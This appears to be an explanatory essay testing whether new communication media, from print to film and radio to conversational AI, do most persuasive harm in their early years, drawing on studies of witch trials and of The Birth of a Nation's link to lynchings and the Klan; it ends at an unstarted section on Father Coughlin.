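# Are communication technologies most dangerous in their first years, before norms form?

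## The claim, where it comes from, and how it can be tested

The early-window hypothesis is the claim that a new communication medium causes most of its persuasive harm in its first years, and that the harm falls as people, institutions and law adapt. Persuasive harm means damage that results when messages change what people believe or do, such as violence, persecution or votes won by deception. It does not include other damage, such as lost sleep or lost newspaper jobs. Writers have applied the idea to the printing press, radio and social media, and more recently to conversational AI, meaning chatbots that can argue with one person at a time.

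If the claim is right, chatbots are most dangerous while they are new, and rules that come later will be too late to prevent most of the damage. But if harm grows with the size of the audience, or begins when a government takes over a medium, a quiet first decade is no reason to think the medium will stay safe.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this claim comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. In an interview with the journalist Walter Isaacson, transcribed in Coconote's *Yuval Noah Harari on Information and AI*, Harari says that almost 200 years passed between the invention of print and the flowering of science in Europe, and that the main effects of print in that time were religious wars and witch hunts. He argues that early publishers wanted sales, and manuals for identifying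 witches sold very well while almost nobody read Copernicus. In his account, people remedied this by slowly building newspapers, scientific associations and other costly institutions that sort reliable information from the rest.

The claim rests on a general argument about information. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, Harari said that truth takes work to establish and is complicated and often painful, while fiction is easy to produce, simple and as flattering as its author likes. More information therefore favours fiction until somebody funds institutions that "tilt the playing field" towards truth. Harari's guest essay *Artificial Intelligence* compares developing AI to learning to drive. Learners are taught to brake first, but with AI people are pressing the accelerator before they have learned to brake. The same essay also weakens the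 analogy with print, because Harari argues that a press could only copy the Bible, whereas an AI can write a new one. If the two technologies differ that much, the history of print may be a poor guide to when AI will be most dangerous.

In *Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today* (2025), the novelist Naomi Alderman tells a similar story over a longer span of history. She counts three "information crises": writing, print and digital communication. She says each brought great gains in knowledge and a long period of instability, and she blames print for hundreds of years of bloodshed over doctrine. She calls her project speculative, and expects the present crisis to continue beyond her readers' lifetimes because society does not yet have the structures to manage so much information.

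Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post he labelled as speculation, applied this history to AI. He repeated other people's suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars, of which the Thirty Years War (1618–1648) was the most destructive, and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. He compared persuasion and the defences against it to weapons and armour, with the advantage passing back and forth. He expected the defences to improve along with the tools, leaving "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that society would become somewhat worse at working out what is true.

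That claim is weaker than Harari's, but in one respect gloomier. People have learned to see through old propaganda, but past propagandists learned slowly, from delayed and noisy signals. A system with access to millions of conversations could learn much faster, so on this reasoning the dangerous period might not end.

The idea that society catches up late long predates these writers. The American sociologist William Ogburn named it cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that machines and other material things change first, and that the laws and customs that go with them change later, after a period of maladjustment. Factory accidents were one of his examples. Dangerous machinery spread through American industry in the late nineteenth century, but most states passed workers' compensation laws only in the 1910s.

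David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the dilemma of control or the Collingridge dilemma, only partly supports the early-window hypothesis. It gives a reason to expect harm before rules, but also a reason why the rules might never catch up, in which case the harm would not fall.

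### Three routes of adaptation

"Adaptation" covers at least three processes. Audiences can grow warier, institutions can check claims, and law can limit what anyone may send. These processes work at different speeds and would leave different evidence.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Photoshop fooled people for a while, but that they then "pretty quickly" came to understand that a picture might be doctored, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He said AI would be like that "on steroids" and would need action by companies, regulation and public education as well. If the danger fades because audiences adapt, a message should affect people less the more experience they have with the medium. In any given year, people who have used it for five years should be harder to persuade than newcomers. A medium that reaches the countryside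 twenty years after the capital should then have a second period of danger there.

Experience can also make users less careful. At the same hearing, Altman worried that users will apply less of their own judgement to what they read as models become more accurate. If users come to trust a medium because it is usually right, it could become more persuasive with age, even when it is wrong.

In Harari's account, harm falls because of institutions that check information. The decline should therefore be slower, taking decades or longer, and should start where those institutions are first established. Two countries with equally old printing trades should see different levels of harm if only one has independent newspapers and courts. If those institutions later decay, the harm should return, however old the medium is.

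The effect of law should be the easiest to detect, because harm should drop soon after a rule takes effect on one side of a border and not on the other. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin gave the cautionary example of Section 230, a 1996 provision of US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. According to Tech Policy Press, he called the decision to give a young industry that breathing space a mistake that he did not want to repeat with AI. Most of the harms he listed (child exploitation, cyberbullying, online drug sales) do not come from persuasion, so the example shows a legislature choosing to wait more than it shows a window of dangerous persuasion. Law can also make matters worse, because a licensing rule that keeps lies off the air can keep the political opposition off it too.

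### Three rival explanations

The first rival explanation is that harm depends on who controls the medium. Lisa Klaassen, in Engelsberg Ideas' *After the Eighth Great Power*, argues that the Nazi innovation in radio was "less about content than about control": the state took over the broadcaster, subsidised cheap receivers and left the country with one voice. (The German evidence is more complicated than that.) Scholars call it media capture when a government, party or owner decides what a medium carries and shuts rivals out. On this view the medium's age hardly matters, so harm should rise sharply when somebody captures it, whether in its third year or its sixtieth, and fall when rivals get back in.

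A second possibility is that harm simply grows with reach, the share of a population that a medium reaches. A medium with few users can't do much to a country. Klaassen also writes that new media take a few years to permeate daily life before they transform politics, which is consistent with this explanation. Harm would then rise throughout the adoption window, the period in which a medium spreads from a few users to most of a population, and stay high afterwards.

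The remaining rival explanation is that harm comes mostly from hostility and crisis that existed before the broadcast. Harari himself gives an example in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), a podcast interview transcript. He blames Facebook's algorithms for spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar before the ethnic cleansing of 2016–2018, but adds that Facebook was not the only reason, because deep hatred of the Rohingya existed long before. If this explanation is right, harm should follow wars, economic crashes and feuds, and the same medium at the same age would contribute to a massacre in one country and do very little in a neighbouring one.

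| Explanation | When harm should be greatest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early window | In the first years, falling as audiences, institutions or law adapt | Large harm from a mature medium, with adaptation well advanced |
| Control | Whenever one party captures the medium | Large harm from an open medium with many competing owners |
| Reach | Late in the adoption window and after it | Harm that falls while the audience is still growing |
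| Prior hostility and crisis | During conflict or collapse, at any age of the medium | Large harm in a calm society with no old quarrel to exploit |

These explanations can all be partly true. A crisis may bring to power the party that then captures the radio, and a captured medium may reach more people because the state hands out receivers. A single disaster will therefore often fit three of the four rows. The informative cases are those where one factor is present without another, such as an old medium that has been captured or a new one that spreads fast through a peaceful country.

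### Harm per person and harm in total

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how strongly a message affects each person who receives it with how much it damages society as a whole. The damage also depends on how many people receive the message and on what the people it persuades go on to do.

Economists measure the first with the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour because of it, among those not already behaving that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, give the formula as

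$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here T is the treatment group, which had access to the message, and C is a comparison group. For each group, *y* is the share that behaves in the way of interest and *e* is the share that actually received the message. The share that would have behaved that way with no message is *y*₀.

Suppose a new radio station backs a party. In towns that can receive it, half the voters listen and 43% vote for the party. In similar towns out of range, nobody listens and 40% vote for it. The persuasion rate is the share of listeners not already supporting the party who switched to it. Of every 100 voters in range, 50 listen. Of those 50, 20 already supported the party and 3 of the other 30 switched, so the persuasion rate is 10%. The same figure comes from dividing the 3-percentage-point difference in votes by the difference in listening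 (0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06), then by the 60% of voters who were not already supporters (0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10).

Suppose the audience then adapts, so that the persuasion rate halves to 5%, while listening spreads from half the voters to all of them. There are now 60 listeners left to persuade, and 3 of them switch, as before. If the share of unconvinced people stays the same, total harm falls only when the persuasion rate shrinks by a larger factor than reach grows. That is hard to achieve while a medium is being adopted. If a medium goes from 5% of the population to 80%, its reach grows sixteenfold, and a starting persuasion rate of 10% would have to drop below about 0.6% before total harm was lower than at the start. So the early-window hypothesis could hold for individual listeners even if total harm to the country is not greatest in the early years.

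The persuasion rate also has limits. It counts honest and dishonest influence alike and doesn't measure severity, so a changed vote and a neighbour denounced to the police each count once. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, by the econometricians Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee, shows that the usual formula often overstates the true causal rate. One problem is that people choose what to watch. The formula takes its effect from people whose exposure differed between the groups, then divides it by the unconvinced share of the whole population, even though those people may be quite unlike the population as a whole.

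A later paper, *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024), compares the change over time in a group that received a message with the change in a group that did not, assuming the two would otherwise have changed in parallel. This method suits questions about timing better than a comparison at a single point in time, but most published estimates for older media use the simpler formula.

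### How hills stand in for an experiment

Nobody can assign radio stations to countries at random. Comparing listeners with non-listeners does not help much, because people who tune in to a party's station may have liked the party already. Comparing towns near a transmitter with towns far away has the same flaw, because broadcasters build transmitters near cities and supporters.

Researchers can use terrain to get around this problem. Hills weaken FM radio and television signals, so two villages at the same distance from a mast can get very different reception if a ridge stands in front of one of them. Researchers use the position, height and power of each transmitter and the elevation of the ground in between to calculate the signal each village should receive. They then calculate the signal it would receive if the ground were flat. Holding the flat-ground figure constant removes the influence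 of distance and power, so the remaining variation comes from hills in the way. Researchers usually also adjust for each village's own altitude and ruggedness, since mountain villages may be poorer or vote differently for reasons unrelated to radio.

The result is a natural experiment, in which an accident of geography takes the place of random assignment. Researchers have to assume that the ridge affects votes or violence only by blocking the signal. They can check this by comparing villages with good and bad predicted reception in the years before the station went on air. If the villages already differed then, that casts doubt on the design.

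Even a well-designed study of this kind measures only the effect of being able to receive a station. The persuasion-rate formula can convert this into an effect per listener if we know how many people listened. People in a village behind the ridge may hear about the broadcast from relatives, which makes the measured effect too small. Comparing villages also misses any effect the station had on the whole country at once, such as changing what politicians dared to say.

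### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

Most such studies look at one election or one outbreak of violence. A large effect in a medium's eighth year is compatible with a falling trend, a rising trend or no trend. To detect a decline, a researcher needs to make the same comparison at several dates. Even then, the persuasion rate may change as the medium spreads because the audience has changed, since the first households to buy a radio or go online tend to be richer and better educated than the last.

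Content changes too, and the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow collected show how little we can infer from a medium's age. Television's arrival in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s reduced voter turnout at a rate of 4.4%. Fox News, a new channel on what was by then an old medium, moved votes to the Republicans between 1996 and 2000 at a rate of 11.6%. Canvassers who knocked on doors in New Haven in 1998 raised turnout at a rate of 15.6% using the oldest medium, face-to-face conversation. These rates can't refute the early-window hypothesis, although they contradict it at face value, because they measure different acts (staying home, switching parties and turning out) and the messages had little in common. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and the audience's prior beliefs.

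People who argue from history cite witch hunts and Nazi radio because those were catastrophes. Hardly anybody asks how the telephone affected politics in its first twenty years, or why no dictatorship followed in Sweden, where radio spread in the same decades as in Germany. A sample of famous disasters will make new media look dangerous whether or not newness contributed to the harm, so a test must also include cases where no disaster followed.

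The worst problem may be the vagueness of "early". Robinson's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, dates the witch-hunting hysteria to about 1500 to 1700. Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s, so this early harm began some fifty years after the invention and ended about 250 years after it. Altman's window for Photoshop lasted a few years at most, but even its starting date is unclear. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) placed the program's emergence in the late 1990s and early 2000s, although it had been on sale since 1990. If the early period can last three years or 250, and can start at invention or at mass use, almost any disaster can be counted as early.

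Researchers can avoid fitting the adoption window to the harm by setting it from figures on ownership or use before they look at when the harm occurred. A massacre or a stolen election that comes after most of the population has the medium then counts against the hypothesis, even if the medium still felt new to people at the time.

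## Print in Central Europe, 1450–1650

Printed books appeared in Europe around 1450, when Johannes Gutenberg was at work in the German city of Mainz. Within a few decades, printers had set up in more than two hundred cities. *What is an Incunabulum?*, a chapter on the economist Johan Fourie's website, puts their output at about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next hundred. No single power controlled these printers. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Central Europe, was divided into hundreds of principalities and self-governing cities, so a printer who fell out with one ruler could move to another's lands.

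Writers blame print in this period mainly for the witch hunts, which are Harari's chief example, and for the wars that followed the Protestant Reformation. The witch hunts are the better test because killing people for an imaginary crime is plainly a persuasive harm, and because researchers have dated thousands of the trials. In *Germany*, a chapter on why the country killed so many, the historian Dillinger (2019) estimates that German courts executed almost 25,000 people for witchcraft. That is about half the European total, in a region with about a fifth of Europe's population.

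### The witch-hunting manual

Many accounts put much of the blame for the persecution of witches on one book, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"). The Lilly Library (2026), Indiana University's rare-book library, calls it the "prime mover." Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published it in 1487. He argued that witches were part of a conspiracy with the devil, so rulers could no longer dismiss them as village eccentrics. He told ordinary town judges how to question and convict them, and he approved of torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, all of which courts were supposed to restrict. The first edition also carried a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians, so this legal handbook appeared to have the Church's blessing.

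Theologians and inquisitors had worked out most of Kramer's theory earlier in the fifteenth century, and courts around the western Alps were trying people for witchcraft before anyone in Europe had printed a book. But print could carry the theory from a small circle of churchmen to hundreds of lay judges.

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether it did. They followed 553 towns and cities of at least 2,000 people in and around the Empire from 1400 to 1650 and recorded the year each held its first witch trial, if it held one. A city left the sample after its first trial, so the study measures how the practice spread, not how many people each city killed. Only about a quarter of the cities held a trial.

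To measure exposure to the *Malleus*, the three sociologists searched a catalogue of early printed books and found 28 editions from nine cities. That is a lot, since most books of the time, including the other witch-hunting manuals, had only one. For each year they counted the editions of the previous ten years, first as a plain total and then weighted by distance:

$$E_{it} = \sum_j \frac{N_{jt}}{\sqrt{d_{ij}}}$$

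Here *N* is the number of editions printed in city *j* during the ten years before year *t*, and *d* is the distance between cities *i* and *j*. An edition printed 400 km away counts half as much as one printed 100 km away. The researchers measured exposure to other cities' trials in the same way, using the number of people tried instead of the number of editions. They also adjusted for religious battles, weather, forms of government and each city's place in the trade network.

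The table gives the main results as multiples of the odds that a city would hold its first trial in a given year, calculated from the study's coefficients. A value of 1 means no effect.

| One-standard-deviation rise in | Odds multiplied by | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Malleus* editions in the past ten years | 1.3 | 1.03 to 1.7 |
| The same editions, weighted by distance | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.07 |
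| People tried in the past ten years, weighted by distance | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| Direct trade links to other cities | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Links to cities that were themselves well connected | 12 | 1.4 to 109 |

The book's effect is small. In an average year, roughly one city in 900 held its first trial, and going from about one recent edition to nearly three would raise that to about one in 700. Doten-Snitker and colleagues also call the association modest, and suggest that their estimate would be larger if they knew how many copies each printer made and where the copies went.

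There is a more serious problem, I think anyone reading the table would notice, in its second row.

They had expected cities nearer the presses to start trials sooner, but found no such pattern. The only remaining measure is the total number of editions, which is the same for every city in a given year. The evidence for the book's effect therefore comes from comparing decades with many editions to decades with few, and anything else that changed between those decades could explain the difference.

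Printers may also have reissued the *Malleus* because people already wanted witch trials. The study counters that only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. But printers sold books far beyond their own cities, so a lack of local trials doesn't rule out demand elsewhere. The sample also leaves out villages and small towns, where some of the worst hunts took place.

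Nearby trials mattered much more than the book. Magistrates who had read about witches seem to have needed to see other towns act before they acted too. Some of this may be coincidence, because neighbouring towns often shared a prince, a run of bad harvests or a travelling witch-finder. Even so, the estimate for nearby trials is large and fairly precise, while the estimate for links to well-connected cities is too uncertain for its size to mean much.

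The effect of the *Malleus* depended greatly on who read it. Nuremberg's council was consulting the book by 1489, two years after it came out, yet Dillinger finds that the city seems never to have executed anyone for witchcraft. Authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s, and the electorate of Trier went on to execute about 700 people.

### Whether a peak after 140 years is early

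Dillinger dates the two great German waves of witch trials to around 1590 and 1630. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017), an economic study of 21 countries, places the Europe-wide peaks around 1590 and 1610, with 60% of prosecutions between 1560 and 1630.

| Date | Event | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| c. 1450 | First printed books | 0 |
| 1487 | First edition of the *Malleus* | 37 |
| 1487–1520 | First run of editions, about half the total | 37–70 |
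| 1517 | Luther's Ninety-five Theses | 67 |
| c. 1555 | Trials begin to rise steeply | 105 |
| 1574–1620 | Second run of editions | 124–170 |
| c. 1590 | First German peak | 140 |
| c. 1630 | Second German peak | 180 |
| 1652 | Trier bans witch trials | 202 |

These dates fit the early-window hypothesis badly. Leeson and Russ find almost no trials anywhere in Europe around 1500, when printing was fifty years old and the *Malleus* had been out for more than a decade. Trials began to rise steeply in the 1550s, in the middle of a gap of more than fifty years between editions. The town of Wiesensteig held one of the first large German hunts in 1562–63, over a decade before printers took the book up again. The second run of editions can't have started the rise, though it may well have contributed to the hunts that followed.

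Whether 1590 counts as "early" depends on whose use of print we measure. Most Central Europeans still could not read in 1650. If a medium's early years last until most people use it themselves, print was still in its early years throughout the witch hunts.

But the judges, clergy and town councillors who ran the trials had adopted print long before. By the 1520s the *Malleus* was a standard work in Central European libraries. A reasonable adoption window for this group is about 1450 to 1520. The German trials peaked 70 and 110 years after that window closed, when everyone running a court had grown up with printed books.

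Peasants mostly heard about the devil's conspiracy from priests, who preached about it, and from officials, who read confessions aloud before executions. Dillinger describes how villagers then mixed the theory with their own beliefs. In Saxony in 1536, for example, a friendly household spirit in the form of a dragon appeared in trial records as a demon lover. Print supplied some of the material, but most of the population received it through speech, a much older medium.

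A defender of the hypothesis could answer that print took effect slowly, so its "first years" should cover a longer period. Doten-Snitker and colleagues found no immediate link between new editions and first trials, and they argue that people needed time to read the book, discuss it and watch what others did. This is plausible and could explain a delay of decades. But it doesn't explain why familiarity with print gave so little protection, since the killing increased over the century in which readers should have been growing warier.

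The simple reach explanation does better up to 1630, because books and trials increased together. It fails afterwards, when printers kept producing more books while the trials died away.

### Competition between churches

Leeson and Russ argue instead that the Reformation did more than the press to cause the witch trials. After 1517 Catholics and Protestants competed for the same believers. Ordinary people already feared witches and wanted protection, so a church could advertise its power over the devil by prosecuting witches. Where Catholicism was secure, as in Spain and Italy, the Church had no need to advertise and could use its inquisitions against religious rivals instead.

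The two economists collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft between 1300 and 1850. They had no good figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they used 424 battles from the wars of religion to measure competition between the two groups. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people tried. When they compared each country only with itself and removed trends common to all of Europe, the figure fell to about 3%. Battles in the following two decades did not predict trials, which supports the result because later battles could not have caused earlier trials.

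The geography of the trials also supports their argument. Germany and Switzerland, where the Reformation began, account for 61% of the people tried. Italy had 50 prosecutions per million inhabitants, against 1,373 in Germany and 9,796 in Switzerland. Yet Italy had taken up printing within about fifteen years of Gutenberg, and Venice became one of the largest book producers in Europe. If a new medium were enough to set off a witch hunt, Italy should have had a severe one.

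The timing is less convincing. Leeson and Russ acknowledge a lull in religious warfare from about 1585 to 1615, which they call a cold war, and both of their peaks in witch trials fall inside it. If religious tension was high even without battles, then battles are a poor measure of it. Doten-Snitker and colleagues found that first trials in the cities they studied were more common in decades with many battles, but less common in cities close to the fighting. They suggest that a wider religious upheaval may have produced both the wars and the trials.

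Harvest failure, the other popular explanation, is harder to judge. Dillinger shows that German courts were obsessed with weather magic, and that the worst hunts were in wine-growing regions, where one frost could ruin a village. Neither statistical study finds a clear effect of weather, but both use reconstructed temperatures, which may miss a single hailstorm that set off a panic.

### Print and the Reformation

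Even if the *Malleus* did little, print could have contributed to the witch hunts indirectly by helping to divide the churches. The evidence that print helped divide them is fairly strong. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

Cities with presses were also richer, larger and better educated, so simply comparing them with other cities would not show that printing affected their religion. Rubin, an economist, therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from there, so closer cities were more likely to get a press early for reasons unrelated to their religion. The method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone. That is a strong assumption, because Mainz lies on the Rhine, and people and ideas travelled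 along the same routes as printers.

The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied competition among printers in *New Media and Competition* (2019). They used the deaths of printers, which opened local markets to newcomers, to separate the effect of competition from the other advantages of prosperous cities. Cities with more competition among printers produced more Protestant material and were more likely to adopt the Reformation. A city with one established printer could still produce little that challenged the Church. Print changed Europe's religion as an open medium with many owners, rather than through media capture.

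Religious change is not in itself a harm. Many people became Protestants because they found the arguments convincing, and many of their descendants would call that change the best thing print ever did. A city could also become Protestant without its residents being persuaded. After the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, a prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for everyone in his lands, so a single conversion could change the official religion of thousands. Rubin's 29 points therefore can't be read as a persuasion rate, and they don't measure deaths or deception.

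Print's role in the wars is uncertain. Rulers fought over territory and power as well as doctrine, and no estimate covers the whole chain from presses to Protestantism to war to witch trials. Even if print contributed to both the wars and the witch trials, the worst of them came in the first half of the seventeenth century, more than 150 years after Gutenberg.

### Censors, critics and courts

Authorities tried to control print almost from the start. In 1487, the year of the *Malleus*, Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to obtain church approval before publishing. In 1521 the emperor Charles V banned Luther's writings on pain of death and confiscation. Leeson and Russ note that many German territories ignored the ban or never published it, and Charles had to suspend it temporarily in 1526. Rome issued its first general Index of Prohibited Books in 1559.

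Censorship didn't protect anyone from witch trials, because the censors were looking for heresy and Kramer's book included a papal bull. It sometimes protected the witch-hunters. The Church put the physician Johann Weyer on the Index after he argued in 1563 that many supposed witches were sick or deluded. In 1592, during Trier's first great witch hunt, church officials stopped the printing of an attack on the trials by Cornelius Loos, a Catholic priest there, then imprisoned him and made him recant.

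Critics of the witch trials also used print, but their books did not quickly reduce the persecution. Weyer published a generation before the German trials first peaked. Reginald Scot's *The Discoverie of Witchcraft* (1584) mocked the evidence against witches, but he wrote in English, which few German judges could read. The best-known German attack, the Jesuit Friedrich Spee's *Cautio Criminalis*, appeared in 1631, during the second wave of trials. Spee told the German princes that they were letting badly trained judges torture anyone they liked.

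Spee may have helped to end the witch trials in at least one state. The philosopher Leibniz later reported that Johann Philipp von Schönborn, the archbishop who stopped them in Mainz, had known Spee and been persuaded by his arguments. Dillinger attributes the decision to Schönborn's wish to strengthen his government's authority over local courts. Both explanations could be true. In the Palatinate, the sceptical writer Hermann Witekind influenced the government, and the state executed nobody for witchcraft. But it also had a well-organised central administration, so the effect of his ideas is hard to separate from that of good government.

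The evidence for courts is much better. The imperial criminal code of 1532 told judges without legal training to consult learned jurists, especially before using torture. Doten-Snitker and colleagues cite the code as an example of the *Malleus* influencing law, because it made harmful magic a capital crime. Dillinger, however, points out that the code ignored pacts with the devil and witches' gatherings, and he thinks Germany would never have become the centre of the hunts if judges had followed it. Many did not, because princes and cities had won the right to replace it with their own laws and often left lay judges unsupervised.

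The duchy of Württemberg, in the southwest, shows how supervising local courts could limit executions for witchcraft. From 1572 its courts had to report every criminal trial to a central council dominated by trained lawyers, which decided whether they could use torture. Württemberg executed about 180 people for witchcraft out of a population of roughly 430,000. The neighbouring county of Hohenberg had similar weather and the same books for sale, but small winegrowers influenced its town courts. It executed about 440 of its roughly 15,000 inhabitants, some 70 times as many relative to population.

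Johnson and Koyama (2014) found similar evidence in France. *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* compares 21 regions between 1550 and 1700. They used tax revenue per person as a sign of how far the central state's authority extended, arguing that collecting taxes required uniform, properly run courts. A one-standard-deviation rise in taxes was associated with about half as many trials. The number of regions holding any trials fell from 12 to 7 to 3 over the three periods studied.

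Johnson and Koyama also explain why central judges would be stricter. Each trial spread fear to neighbouring districts, which then demanded their own trials. A local court could ignore those effects, but a court responsible for the whole country had to deal with them. The strong influence of nearby trials in the German data fits this account. The witch-hunters' arguments also fit it, since they wanted looser rules because they knew they could not win under the normal ones. The French demonologist Jean Bodin wrote that regular procedure would not punish one witch in a million.

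Leeson and Russ give the state a smaller role. In their test, lower tax revenue was associated with more people tried for witchcraft, but the link disappeared when they adjusted for population. The test covers only six countries, not including Germany or Switzerland. They attribute the decline in trials to the Peace of Westphalia, which fixed the religious map of the Empire in 1648 and left the churches with less to compete for.

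The dates alone can't show whether religious peace or court reform reduced the killing, since Trier banned witch trials in 1652 and other German states reformed their courts in the same years. But Württemberg's council restrained its courts from 1572, through the worst decades of religious conflict and both peaks in German witch trials, so peace between the churches can't explain the low death toll there. Of the three kinds of adaptation, only better courts have a well-documented effect on the killing. Censors targeted other books, and the critics seem to have mattered mainly where they persuaded someone with power over judges.

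Even after German governments made witch trials almost impossible, they still accepted that witches existed, and some villages went on demanding executions. In 1745 leading men from the village of Alleshausen gained influence over the central court of Marchtal, a small territory ruled by an abbot. They rejected jurists' opinions until they found opinions that suited them. The hunt that followed in the 1750s was one of the last large ones in Germany, three centuries after Gutenberg's first books.

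## Film and radio in the United States, 1915–1945

Film and radio each reached most Americans within about twenty years, so their early years are easier to date than print's. Nickelodeons, shopfront cinemas that charged five cents, began to spread in 1905, and by 1922 a single comedy had sold 40 million tickets in a country of about 110 million people. Regular radio broadcasting began in 1920. About 40% of families owned a set by 1930, and about 80% by 1940. The adoption window was therefore roughly 1905 to 1925 for film and 1920 to 1940 for radio. Private companies owned the cinemas and most of the stations, and no government or party took control of either medium.

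### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation*, a three-hour silent epic about the American Civil War and its aftermath, opened in February 1915. It portrays Black men as villains and sexual predators, and its heroes are the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group that had terrorised Black Southerners after the war and broken up in the 1870s. In November 1915 a preacher named William Simmons founded a new Klan in Georgia and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes. The new Klan took its white robes and burning crosses from the film, and by 1924 it had more than 4 million members.

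In an economics paper, Ang (2023) tried to estimate how much violence the film *The Birth of a Nation* caused. About 10 million people, roughly a fifth of white adults, saw it in its first two years. It needed an orchestra, special projectors and a large theatre, so touring companies took it from town to town for nearly five years. Ang's assistants traced this roadshow through newspaper advertisements and found that it reached 621 counties by the end of 1919. When the film reached a town depended mostly on the town's size, its distance from big cities and its theatres, so Ang could compare violence in each county just before and after the film arrived, using other counties in the same state and week as a benchmark.

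In an average week, roughly one county in 3,300 had a lynching (a killing by a mob). In the month after the film arrived, the weekly risk was higher by about one in 900, which Ang describes as a fourfold increase. Race riots rose by a similar factor. Because these events were so rare, both results depend on just 15 counties that had a lynching or riot in the year after the film arrived. If the film had no effect, increases this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time for lynchings and 30% of the time for riots.

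Ang also assigned the counties random arrival dates 500 times. Only two of these assignments produced a larger jump in lynchings than the real dates did, but 37 produced a larger jump in riots. The evidence is therefore fairly good for lynchings but weak for riots.

Cinema in general doesn't seem to have been the cause. *Mickey*, a comedy that sold 40 million tickets, also toured the country, and no rise in violence followed it. The 15 counties were more likely to be in the South than the other counties on the roadshow, and they had more racial violence in their past. Ang suggests that *The Birth of a Nation* helped people who were already racist to act together. This fits the view that prior hostility explains the violence at least as well as it fits the early-window hypothesis.

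### The second Klan

By 1930, 56% of the counties that had shown *The Birth of a Nation* had at some point had a Klan chapter, compared with 25% of other counties. Counties that showed the film were larger and more urban, so Ang used whether a county had a theatre in 1914, the year before the film's release, as a factor that made a screening more likely but should not otherwise have affected the Klan. After adjusting for population, railway distance, newspapers and other differences, he found that counties with theatres had no worse a record of racial discrimination than counties without them. Using this method, he estimated that showing the film raised the chance of a Klan chapter by 66 percentage points.

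The estimated effect of 66 points is about twice the raw gap, so we should treat it with caution. Ang offers two reasons for the difference. He must have missed some showings, so the film had played in some of the counties he counted as unexposed. Distributors also sought out wealthy towns, while the Klan recruited mainly from the lower middle class. Both reasons are reasonable, but the true effect could still be much smaller.

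The governor of Kansas banned the film until the mid-1920s, which makes the state a useful check. Kansas counties with theatres were no more likely to get a Klan chapter than those without, as we would expect if theatres mattered only because they showed this film. But Ang also reports that Klan membership rates in Kansas were 50–100% higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, so the Klan could evidently recruit very well without local screenings.

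The dates raise a similar doubt. Records show only five chapters before the end of 1919, when the roadshow finished, and 1,047 by 1925. In 1920, the Klan hired publicists and began paying recruiters a commission on each new member. Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rise and fall, and calls Ang's analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed." According to Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, Ang had no chance to reply in the same issue.

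Recruiters' commissions explain when the Klan grew, but not where. Ang finds that theatres opened before 1918 predict Klan chapters, but later ones do not. This is not conclusive, because towns with early theatres may have differed in other ways. Most plausibly, *The Birth of a Nation* gave the Klan its look and much of its appeal, and paid recruiters used that appeal to build a mass organisation.

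The film also changed how white Americans talked about each other. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) found that screenings made public language more patriotic and less divisive, and raised military enlistment. The film drew white Northerners and Southerners together by portraying Black Americans as their common enemy.

If Ang is right, some of the harm lasted for generations. Counties that showed the film were about 37 percentage points more likely to have a hate group in the 2000s, and the film raised their rate of hate crimes by an amount equal to 85% of the national average. He attributes nearly all of this to the local Klan chapters, whose members and rituals passed to later groups. These estimates are open to the same doubts about the theatre method, and they cover a much longer period. But the mechanism is a problem for the early-window hypothesis,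 because an organisation that a film helped to start doesn't close down when audiences learn to distrust films.

Some evidence also suggests that audiences did not learn to resist film's influence. Ang cites a 1931 study in which white schoolchildren became more prejudiced after seeing *The Birth of a Nation*, and the effect lasted. The film was then sixteen years old, and these children had grown up with cinema.

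Governments could legally ban The Birth of a Nation. The month it opened, the Supreme Court ruled that films were a business and were not protected as speech by the Constitution. Most white newspapers praised the film, but the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), then a young civil rights organisation, campaigned across the country for bans. Only Kansas and Ohio kept the film out for long, with Ohio's ban lasting about a year and a half. Elsewhere, courts usually overruled local officials who tried to ban it.

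### Father Coughlin

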